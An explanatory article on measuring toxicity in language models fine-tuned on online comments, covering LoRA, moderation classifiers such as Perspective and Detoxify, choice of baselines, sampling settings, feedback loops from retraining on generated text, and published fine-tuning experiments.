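# Toxicity in language models fine-tuned on online comments, and how their comments compare with human ones

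## How models learn from comments and how comments are scored

A comment generator is a language model that writes posts in the style of an online discussion. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on comments that people posted on Reddit, X, 4chan or a news site. Some of those comments are toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public description of Perspective API, a comment-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit runs.

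A model that learns from online comments could end up less toxic than those comments, about as toxic, or more toxic. Two researchers could score the same model's comments and reach opposite conclusions because they compared the scores with different baselines.

### Next-word prediction and fine-tuning

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, write the probability of a whole text $x$ as the product of these steps:

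$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. To produce a comment, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up, can also change how toxic the comment is.

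A base model has had only this kind of training, on a very large and general collection of text. If a comment starts angrily, a base model tends to continue it angrily, because such comments usually continue that way. Most chatbots run on instruction-tuned models. Developers make these by training a base model on examples of good answers, and often then on pairs of answers where one is preferable to the other. They usually also try to discourage harmful output during this training. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

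Fine-tuning on comments still trains the model to predict the next word, but on different text. For a prompt $p$ and a real human comment $r$, the loss is $-\log M(r \mid p)$, where $M(r \mid p)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the comment. The loss is larger when the real comment is less probable, so training raises that probability. The formula does not account for civility, so an insult in the training data is treated as a target like any other sentence.

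In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. For a large model this takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million of its entries. LoRA with $r = 16$ adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold and the memory needed threefold. They got results as good as full fine-tuning or better on the models they tested. The loss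 normally stays the same too, according to *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025).

$B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before the first training step. After training, a developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, a step that *BaLoRA* (2026) describes as merging. Keeping the adapter separate is useful for measuring toxicity, because a developer can switch it off and test the original model on the same prompts.

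Some researchers fine-tune models without direct access to the weights. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, which lets users control only a few training settings.

### Turning a thread into training pairs

A scraped thread is a tree, with a post at the root, comments on the post, and replies to those comments. Fine-tuning requires pairs, each consisting of an input and the comment the model should learn to write.

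Ahmed and colleagues built their dataset from r/news, a Reddit forum where every post links to a news article. They kept only comments that replied directly to the post, because those respond to the article rather than to another user. Pairing each comment with the article's text gave them about 556,000 comments on 14,000 articles. They divided the pairs by date into 333,850 for training, 111,536 for validation and 110,855 for the final test. Splitting by date helps keep test stories out of the training set, but the tone of the news may have become calmer or angrier between the training and test periods, which matters for the choice of baseline.

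Other researchers pair a reply with the comment above it. Pagan and colleagues used posts on X and the replies they received. The fine-tuning data in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) include roughly 5,000 comment–reply pairs from five busy political forums on Reddit. The paper also reports the distribution of toxicity scores in the training data, which is needed to tell whether a model is more toxic than its source. Churina and Jaidka wrote prompts for a political argument in a particular style, built around keywords from real posts, and included no article or parent comment.

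The input affects what kind of hostility the model can learn. A model trained on replies can learn to attack the commenter it is answering, whereas a top-level comment on a news story has no particular commenter to attack.

### What a moderation score measures

A moderation score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, from a classifier that predicts how human raters would label a text. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw built the main Perspective model. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label per comment and trained a neural network to predict that label from the comment's words.

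A comment's toxicity label can be the proportion of raters who found it toxic, as in Civil Comments, a public dataset of about 1.8 million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), a comment that six of ten raters find toxic gets a label of 0.6. About 8% of the comments count as toxic.

The score of a new comment is therefore an estimate of how likely a reader is to see the trait in it. In an example from Perspective's documentation, quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that eight in ten people find it toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that nearly everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that half of readers miss. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw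 normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, so even the eight-in-ten reading is only approximate.

Perspective also scores each text without its context. An early version of Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* reference lists an optional field for the article or parent comment, but the models that Rieder and Skop examined do not use it. So "You would say that" gets the same score whether it replies to a joke or to someone describing an assault.

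Jigsaw calls the traits "attributes". The table summarizes the definitions of the attributes that matter most for comment generators, taken from the documentation of the *perspective package*, which gives access to the service from the R programming language.

| Attribute | Trait | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TOXICITY | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable; likely to drive people out of a discussion | Crowd workers |
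| SEVERE_TOXICITY | Very toxic; reacts less to friendly swearing | Crowd workers |
| INSULT | Insulting or negative towards a person or group | Crowd workers |
| IDENTITY_ATTACK | Hateful towards someone because of their identity | Crowd workers |
| PROFANITY | Swear words and other obscene language | Crowd workers |
| THREAT | Intention to hurt a person or group | Crowd workers |
| ATTACK_ON_AUTHOR | Attack on the writer of the article or post | *New York Times* moderators |
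| ATTACK_ON_COMMENTER | Attack on another commenter | *New York Times* moderators |
| INFLAMMATORY | Meant to provoke or inflame | *New York Times* moderators |
| UNSUBSTANTIAL | Trivial or very short | *New York Times* moderators |
| LIKELY_TO_REJECT | Likely to fail the newspaper's moderation, for any reason | *New York Times* moderators |

The newspaper gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, along with the tags its moderators had attached to rejected comments. The tags came from daily moderation work, and nobody had planned them as training data. Rieder and Skop quote Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, who recalled that most rejections were tagged simply "inflammatory". INFLAMMATORY and LIKELY_TO_REJECT therefore probably overlap a good deal.

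The scores still measure different things. The moderators also rejected comments for being trivial or incoherent, so a high LIKELY_TO_REJECT score is not in itself a sign of hostility. It also reflects one newspaper's standards, which an ordinary Reddit comment might well fail to meet. INFLAMMATORY is a more direct measure of whether a model writes provocative comments, including ones without insults or swearing. Jigsaw classed all the newspaper-based models as experimental and discouraged their use on live sites.

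Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. The most used open alternative is Unitary's *Detoxify*, a set of three classifiers that anyone can download. The first, also called toxic-bert, learned from Wikipedia comments and is the one Pagan and colleagues used. The second learned from Civil Comments, with extra training to reduce false alarms when a comment mentions groups such as gay or Muslim people. The third covers seven languages. All three learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so agreement between Detoxify and Perspective is weaker confirmation than agreement between classifiers trained on unrelated data.

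A score of 0.4 from toxic-bert may not mean the same as 0.4 from Perspective, so a comparison needs to score all comments with the same tool, and preferably on the same date. The date matters because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective, which changed the scores of old texts, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

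### Toxic compared with what

The source level, $S$, is the mean toxicity score of the human comments in the training set, and $G$ is the mean score of the model's comments from the same scoring tool. If $G - S$ is close to zero, the model reproduces the toxicity of its source. A negative difference is attenuation and a positive one is amplification.

In Churina and Jaidka's data, the toxicity scores of human posts and of the output of fine-tuned models have standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.20. With 500 comments on each side, a gap of 0.01 between their average scores could easily be due to chance.

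The training comments are only one possible baseline. Researchers also compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, which isolates what the training changed, or with human replies to the same prompts, which shows how the model differs from people. Those human replies may differ in toxicity from the training comments. If the training comments are mostly about elections and the test articles are mostly about gardening, people will be calmer in the test too.

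In an invented example, a researcher fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model on comments from a quarrelsome forum, then has it comment on 500 newer articles. Its comments have a mean toxicity of 0.18.

| Baseline | Mean toxicity | Fine-tuned model, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 0.30 | 0.12 lower |
| Same model before fine-tuning, same 500 articles | 0.05 | 0.13 higher |
| Human comments on the same 500 articles | 0.16 | 0.02 higher |

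Fine-tuning more than triples the model's toxicity but leaves it 40% less toxic than the forum it learned from. By the definition above this is attenuation, even though training made the model more toxic. The size of the increase also depends on where the model started. If the base model had scored 0.15 on these articles, the same final comments would have been an increase of only 0.03.

In Churina and Jaidka's Twitter experiment, human posts had a mean toxicity of 0.194. Posts by GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.082 when its prompt contained a few example posts. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.180, which is more than twice as high and close to the human score.

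### Averages and shares above a threshold

All of these comparisons use the mean. Many researchers instead choose a threshold and report the share of comments that score above it. Pozzobon and colleagues count a text as toxic above 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 is also common, though Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers often give no reason for choosing it. The mean and the share can move in opposite directions.

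Suppose that two of ten human comments have a toxicity score of 0.90 and the other eight score 0.05. Their mean is 0.22, and 20% of them score above 0.7. Of ten generated comments, one scores 0.80 and nine score 0.30, so their mean is 0.35, but only 10% score above 0.7. The model is more toxic than the people when measured by the mean, but half as toxic when measured by the share of comments above 0.7. With a threshold of 0.25, the model is also more toxic by share, at 100% compared with 20% for the people.

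Both numbers are correct, and a forum would want to know both. A moderator who reviews every comment scoring above 0.7 would have fewer to review from this model than from humans, but someone reading the whole thread would find more slightly hostile comments from the model.

Some studies measure worst-case toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 outputs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores above 0.5. Both depend heavily on the number of outputs. If each comment independently has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic comment in 25 is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or about 72%. With five comments, the chance is about 23%. To compare a model with people on either measure, a researcher needs as many human comments per prompt as generated ones.

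## What training and sampling predict about toxicity

A model that perfectly learned the distribution of its training comments would be as toxic as those comments, on average. The toxicity of real models differs from this because they fit the comments imperfectly, earlier safety training still affects them, and sampling settings change the probabilities of their outputs.

### Why a perfect fit reproduces the source level

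Let $P(r \mid p)$ be the probability that a person answers prompt $p$ with comment $r$. Averaged over many human comments, the training loss is

$$-\sum_r P(r \mid p)\,\log M(r \mid p) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M)$$

The first term, entropy, measures how unpredictable human comments are, and training cannot reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the human ones and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when $M = P$.

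Suppose every reply to a certain post is either hostile or civil, and 20% of human replies are hostile. A model that gives a hostile reply a 20% chance has an average loss of 0.500. The loss rises to 0.545 if the model gives it a 10% chance, and to 0.526 if it gives it 30%. If the model gave it no chance, the loss would be infinite. Training therefore corrects a model that is too civil as well as one that is too hostile.

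Sampling at temperature 1 means drawing tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model computes. If $t(r)$ is the toxicity score of a comment and $M = P$, then

$$G = \mathbb{E}_p \sum_r M(r \mid p)\,t(r) = \mathbb{E}_p \sum_r P(r \mid p)\,t(r) = S$$

The share of comments above any threshold is also equal. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate, because it would make the same mistakes on both sets of comments. The prompts must come from the same mix as the training prompts, though, because toxicity varies with the topic.

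A model that matches the distribution of its source comments almost perfectly has nearly the same level of toxicity. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of comments. If this distance between the model and the source is at most 0.05 for every prompt, their mean toxicity scores differ by at most 0.05, and their shares of comments above a toxicity threshold differ by at most five percentage points.

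A low training loss guarantees very little about how closely a model's toxicity matches that of human comments. The toxicity gap is at most the total variation distance between the model's comments and human ones, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If a model's loss is 0.02 per token above the minimum, the divergence for a 50-token comment is 1, so the limit on the gap is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual gap may be tiny, but finding out requires measuring it.

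### Imperfect fit and leftover training

With unlimited data, minimising this kind of loss leads to the closest model in the chosen family. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) restate this standard result for the tuning of temperature in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. The closest model can still differ considerably from the distribution that produced the data, and fine-tuning data are always limited. *ForTIFAI* (2025) likewise notes that, because capacity and data are finite, any real model's output has statistical quirks that its training text lacks.

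These quirks can raise toxicity. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, with a sample of the web text it was trained on. The training text had a mean Perspective toxicity of 0.133. When GPT-2 continued 5,000 story-writing prompts, with sampling restricted to the 10, 20 or 40 most likely tokens at each step, its output scored about 0.21. GPT-2's average token probabilities closely matched the frequencies in the training text (a correlation of 0.96), but they were flatter, so rare tokens came up too often. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra toxicity to this. Their explanation is plausible, but story prompts are not a random sample of web text, so some of the gap may come from the subject matter.

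Safety training that survives fine-tuning usually lowers toxicity. An instruction-tuned model starts out far more civil than most forums, and a short fine-tuning run may not make it as uncivil as they are. In Churina and Jaidka's Twitter experiment, fine-tuning closed about seven-eighths of the gap between few-shot output and human posts. Starting from a base model avoids some of this problem. According to Mattei and Loureiro, next-token probabilities are fairly accurate after pretraining, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning makes them less accurate.

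The maximum-likelihood argument doesn't cover few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights alone and can exaggerate the style of the examples.

### How temperature changes the share of hostile replies

Temperature $T$ changes each option's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. Below 1, the most likely options become more likely and the rest less likely, and above 1 the probabilities become more equal.

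Suppose the program chooses between two replies, and at a temperature of 1 the hostile one has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers in the odds, giving 1 to 16, or about 6%. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, giving 1 to 2, or about 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the chance of the hostile reply.

A low temperature also makes hostile replies more common when most people would respond with hostility. If 60% of people would answer a post with hostility, a model that has learned this proportion will do so more than 60% of the time at a low temperature.

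| Temperature | Hostile share when 20% of human replies are hostile | Hostile share when 60% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (always the likeliest option) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 69% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 55% |

A real forum has both calm and heated threads. If 10% of human replies are hostile in nine threads out of ten, and 70% are hostile in the tenth, then 16% are hostile overall. At temperature 0.5, a model that had learned this forum perfectly would write hostile replies 1% of the time in the calm threads and 84% of the time in the heated ones. Its overall share would be under 10%, so the average alone would suggest attenuation even though the heated threads had become more hostile.

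Xu and colleagues saw this reversal in GPT-2 Large and in CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Lower temperatures reduced toxicity on the story prompts but increased it on 5,000 of the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-sentences taken from the web. Toxic words are unlikely after a story prompt but likely after an abusive sentence. In the model trained on r/news comments, whose prompts are news articles, profanity rises with temperature, which is consistent with the low-hostility column of the table.

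Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, often 0.9. In a two-way choice, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would remove a hostile option with an 8% chance but keep one with a 20% chance. On the story prompts, Xu and colleagues found that toxicity rose only once the nucleus cut-off reached 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, which suggests that most of the toxic tokens were in the last 10% or 20% of the probability, depending on the model.

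### Why the two-way example is too simple

Programs apply temperature to each token in turn rather than to the whole comment. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls this myopic because the two methods can give different results. The difference matters for toxicity because insults are often formulaic, while civil replies are worded in many ways.

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to one hostile reply, "You idiot", and splits the other 80% equally among 16 civil replies that begin with "I", so that each civil reply has a 5% chance. Every reply is two tokens long. The insult is the most likely single reply, even though civil replies are more likely overall.

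- Temperature 0.5, applied token by token, acts on the choice between "You" and "I". The insult falls to 6%.
- Temperature 0.5, applied to whole replies, gives the insult as much weight as all the civil replies together. It rises to 50%.
- Picking the likeliest token at each step leads to "I", so the insult never appears.
- Beam search, which tracks several partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability, returns the insult every time.

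That lower temperature means less toxicity is a decent rule of thumb for calm prompts and ordinary sampling, but it can fail with beam search. Xu and colleagues found that beam search significantly raised toxicity on the toxic prompts, and the increase was larger when it tracked more candidates.

### Retraining on generated comments

If a new model is trained on a forum that contains comments generated by an older model, it learns from that model's errors as well as from people. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) works out how far such errors can build up.

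Their bound depends on a property that an earlier version, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), calls consistent calibration and the later one renames uniform faithfulness. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the human response, $f(x)$ the model's response and $\phi$ any measure of bias, such as toxicity. A training method is consistently calibrated with error $\delta$ if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x, y) - \phi(x, f(x))\right]\right| \le \delta$$

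where the average runs over prompts, training sets and training runs. The inequality has to hold for any mix of responses to those prompts. With toxicity as $\phi$, the model's output must stay within $\delta$ of the source level however toxic the source is. Sampling from an accurate model satisfies this. Always choosing the likeliest response may not, for the reasons in the table above.

The feedback procedure goes as follows:

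1. Train a model on $n_0$ human examples.
2. Collect $m$ new human examples, and have the current model respond to $k$ new prompts.
3. Add both to the pool and train a new model on everything in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the gap between the model and the original human data never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose that after many rounds the pool as a whole has drifted by $d$. The next model adds an error of up to $\delta$, so its text is off by $d + \delta$, while new human text is off by zero. The pool stops drifting when the mixture of the two is also off by $d$:

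$$d = \frac{k}{m+k}(d + \delta), \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{k}{m}\delta$$

The model trained on that pool is then off by $d + \delta$, which equals the bound. If half the new text comes from people, the original error can at most double. If a tenth of it does, the error can grow up to tenfold, and with no new human text, the error has no limit.

This result assumes that the error $\delta$ doesn't grow with the dataset, that the prompts keep coming from the same distribution, and that a constant share of the responses is model-written, all by the latest model. It also assumes that people keep writing as they did before, which looks doubtful for comment sections, where a hostile reply can provoke another. The procedure doesn't account for users choosing which generated comments to post, or for moderators deleting some of them. Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge most of these limits.

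### The GPT-2 feedback experiment

To test the bound on toxicity, Taori and Hashimoto used GPT-2 small and the 100,000 sentences of RealToxicityPrompts. The model generated the second half of each sentence from the first. They started with 20,000 human examples and added 1,000 human and 4,000 model-written ones in each round. After 13 rounds, the pool held 85,000 examples, about 61% of them model-written. In every round, they fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 again on the whole pool.

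One run of the experiment used nucleus sampling at 0.9, and the other used beam search over ten candidates. Detoxify labelled each continuation as toxic or not. The number of quotation marks served as a rough sign of the repetitive text that GPT-2 tends to produce.

| Measure | Decoding | Human text | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
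| Toxic continuations | Beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text | Nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text | Beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Toxicity never rose above the level in the human text. The first model was already 8.5 points below that level, and under beam search the gap widened to 11.5 points. Taori and Hashimoto describe this as amplifying the bias downward, meaning that the shortfall in toxicity grew.

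Most of the drop in toxicity appeared after the first round of training, before the model was trained on any generated text. Nucleus sampling may be partly responsible, since it excludes the unlikely tokens where Xu and colleagues found much of GPT-2's toxicity. Incomplete fine-tuning may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The bound is very loose here. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $k = 4{,}000$, the factor is 5. Taking the first model's gap of 8.5 points as $\delta$ gives a bound of 42.5 points, which would allow any toxicity rate from 0% to 65.5%. The largest gap in the experiment was about a quarter of that bound. The true $\delta$ may be higher than 8.5 points, because its definition covers every possible mix of responses and the first model was trained on only one.

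Much of the looseness comes from the formula's allowance for infinitely many rounds. Taori and Hashimoto also give a version for a finite number:

$$\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{k}{n_i} \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \frac{n_j - m}{n_j}\right)\delta$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the pool in round $i$. For 13 rounds the factor is about 1.96, so the limit is about 17 points, or a toxicity rate between 6% and 40%. That is a more useful prediction, although it still doesn't reveal which way toxicity will move.

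With beam search, the final model produced 5.7 quotation marks per text, which exceeds even this version of the bound, about 4.8. Taori and Hashimoto expected beam search to cause problems because it doesn't behave like sampling and so falls outside the theorem's conditions. They reduced the count to 0.8 by deliberately overfitting the model with five times as many training steps. Overfitting also made the text less coherent and raised the rate of memorised training text from 11% to 25%, which is a drawback when that text is other people's comments.

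### Newer tests of repeated training

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and dates from 2019, so it is a weak guide to current models. Researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment with newer models, but the studies below measure other traits across rounds of retraining, so they are only indirectly relevant to toxicity.

The study with the closest set-up is *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), in which Kovač, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned base models of one to two billion weights on human posts and then on a growing pool of human and generated posts, for 20 generations. When the human posts were tweets by US senators, extreme left-wing and right-wing posts became rarer and neutral ones more common. If hostile comments behave like extreme tweets, repeated training should make a model's comments milder. But the direction of drift can depend on the human data. The average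 political lean shrank when the human tweets leaned strongly either way, grew when they leaned moderately left, and reversed when they leaned moderately right.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as misanthropy or a tendency to give harmful advice, then repeatedly trained new copies on the previous model's output, with no fresh human text. The feedback bound is infinite in that situation, yet the traits mostly persisted or faded. In tests on base models trained on free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. In one run that amplified harmful behaviour, the model ended up writing short, repetitive abuse that called the reader a fool and a waste of space. That run used only 30 documents per round, and the effect disappeared with 50.

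Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did find growing social bias in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies that it had partly written itself. In one series, its social bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while it got steadily better at predicting its training text. That is weak evidence that the model was improving overall, because the text was increasingly its own, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%. Still, a developer who watched only the training loss would have missed the growing bias, and could miss growing toxicity in the same way.

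Fresh human text helps in practice as well as in theory. In language-model experiments over 50 rounds, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) found that including a modest share of human text kept the output diverse, while training only on generated text did not.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) did measure toxicity in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, but they did not retrain the models. They passed texts along a chain of models, each of which rewrote or continued the text it received. Toxicity settled towards particular levels more strongly than length did. The toxicity of a thread in which bots answer each other could drift in this way even if nobody retrained the bots.

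In these newer studies, preference training produces the clearest amplification. Roe and colleagues also kept updating one model on pairs of answers, with its own latest output as the preferred answer and the original model's output as the rejected one. Two of the traits they tried, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone, grew with each round and became extreme in some runs. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. A developer who kept updating a comment generator to favor its own most upvoted comments would be doing something close to updating the same model each round, and hostility could grow in the same way if hostile comments attracted the votes.

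## Experiments that fine-tune models on more and less hostile text

If a model learns hostility from its training comments, then among copies of the same model trained on different comments, the one trained on the most hostile comments should score highest for toxicity. Researchers have tested this with political replies, whole online communities and 4chan posts. The results mostly fit the prediction, but they are harder to interpret for instruction-tuned models, which can become more toxic even after fine-tuning on text that contains nothing hostile.

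### Political replies from Twitter and Reddit

In a paper revised in 2025, Churina and Jaidka fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first was trained on Twitter replies to members of the US Congress, the second on r/ChangeMyView (a strictly moderated Reddit forum for structured debate), and the third on both. They chose the two sources for contrast. Among posts that engaged with someone else's view, human annotators had marked 43.9% on Twitter as uncivil, compared with 29.5% on Reddit.

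The training sets were small, at about 2,900 Twitter posts and 1,400 Reddit posts. Churina and Jaidka trained each copy for four passes through its set, prompted it with keywords from posts outside the training set, and scored the output with Perspective.

| Source | Human posts | GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.194 | 0.082 (few-shot) | 0.180 |
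| r/ChangeMyView | 0.180 | 0.064 (few-shot) | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.187 | about 0.07 (zero-shot) | 0.176 |

The rows labelled "baseline" in the paper's table give scores for human-written messages from the original datasets. The text makes this clear, but a reader could easily take the label to mean the model before fine-tuning.

Churina and Jaidka's main claim, stated in the abstract, is that cross-platform fine-tuning, here on both Twitter and Reddit, "amplifies toxicity". The model trained this way was about two and a half times as toxic as it was zero-shot, but its toxicity score was 0.011 lower than that of the human posts. It therefore roughly matched the toxicity of its sources, as did the model trained only on Twitter. Only the model trained on Reddit alone was more toxic than its source, by 0.03.

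The paper also gives an effect size of 0.8 without naming the comparison. The measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. For the Reddit copy and the human posts on Reddit, with standard deviations of 0.160 and 0.140, it comes to

$$d = \frac{0.210 - 0.180}{\sqrt{(0.160^2 + 0.140^2)/2}} \approx 0.20$$

That is a small effect, below the 0.3 threshold Churina and Jaidka use for highlighting results in the table. Comparing the Reddit copy with few-shot output instead gives a $d$ of about 1.2. Comparing the copy trained on both sources with zero-shot output gives a $d$ between 0.7 and 1.0, assuming the zero-shot scores have a standard deviation of about 0.07. So the reported 0.8 is probably the gap between fine-tuned and untuned models, and it can't be the gap between the Reddit copy and people.

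A more basic problem with using this experiment to test whether hostile text makes hostile models is that the two sets of human posts differ by only 0.014 in mean toxicity, at most a tenth of a standard deviation, although the annotators found much more incivility on Twitter. Even models that copied the posts perfectly would show almost no difference. The order was actually reversed in the models, with the one trained on the more civil forum scoring higher.

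The clearest sign that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models picked up the tone of their sources is that they disagreed with or criticised other people about as strongly as human users did. A language model rated this on a scale from 0 to 12, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human annotators. Human posts from Twitter averaged 8.06, and output from the model fine-tuned on Twitter averaged 8.22. For Reddit, the averages were 7.86 for humans and 7.72 for the model. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's zero-shot output scored 1.76 in the Twitter style and 0.92 in the Reddit style.

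Churina and Jaidka tried two ways of making the output more civil. They filtered uncivil posts out of the training data, but the adversarial framing of the Twitter posts remained, since a post can accuse a politician of corruption without any word that a filter would catch. They also asked for politeness in the prompt. The untuned model's toxicity score was already low, at about 0.07, and the instruction barely changed it (0.066 zero-shot and 0.076 few-shot). The instruction did reduce personal attacks, but it couldn't fully offset uncivil training data, and it often produced bland invitations to share ideas. One reply was a polite call for a more transparent government but ended with hashtags including #sheisacrook, perhaps because the prompts contained keywords from real posts.

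All three fine-tuned copies had toxicity scores between 0.176 and 0.210. They may have learned this level from sources that were about equally toxic, or any fine-tuning might have weakened the model's safety training and raised its toxicity by a similar amount. Churina and Jaidka did not fine-tune a copy on harmless text, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Harmless training data can raise toxicity too

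Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested how training on harmless text changes a model's toxicity. They trained LoRA adapters for six small instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, using one pass through Dolly, a public set of 15,000 examples of tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text.

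Each model then received 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were random half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 came from the most toxic part of that collection, and 400 concerned race, age, gender or religion. Each model always output the most likely next token, and a classifier trained to detect hate speech labelled the resulting text. This classifier detects abuse aimed at groups, so it can miss an ordinary insult that Perspective would catch.

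| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning had made all four Llama and Gemma models less toxic. Brief fine-tuning on harmless data undid much or all of that improvement in three of them but hardly changed Llama-2-7B. It also raised the toxicity of both Phi models.

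Most of the increase came from the highly toxic prompts. Gemma-2B's toxicity rose from 1.5% to 14.6% on these, and from 0.5% to 3.7% on random prompts. In the other four models whose toxicity increased, it rose by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points on random prompts. Highly toxic prompts would be common for a model that replies to angry commenters, but not for one that comments on news articles.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes and a way to tell them apart. If the models are forgetting their safety training, each should drift back towards the toxicity of its own base version. If they are learning something from Dolly itself, they should all end up at a similar level. The results partly fit both. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B finished within 0.6 points of their base versions, which is consistent with forgetting. But Gemma-2B overshot its base version by 3.8 points, too much to attribute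 to chance with 2,400 prompts, and Llama-2-7B moved slightly further from its base version. The gap between the most and least toxic of the six models shrank from 5.7 points to 3.0, which is consistent with learning from shared data.

If fine-tuning removed the effects of a comment generator's safety training, the model could produce much more toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 had a toxicity probability above 98% on toxic prompts, while versions with safety-oriented fine-tuning produced much less toxic text.

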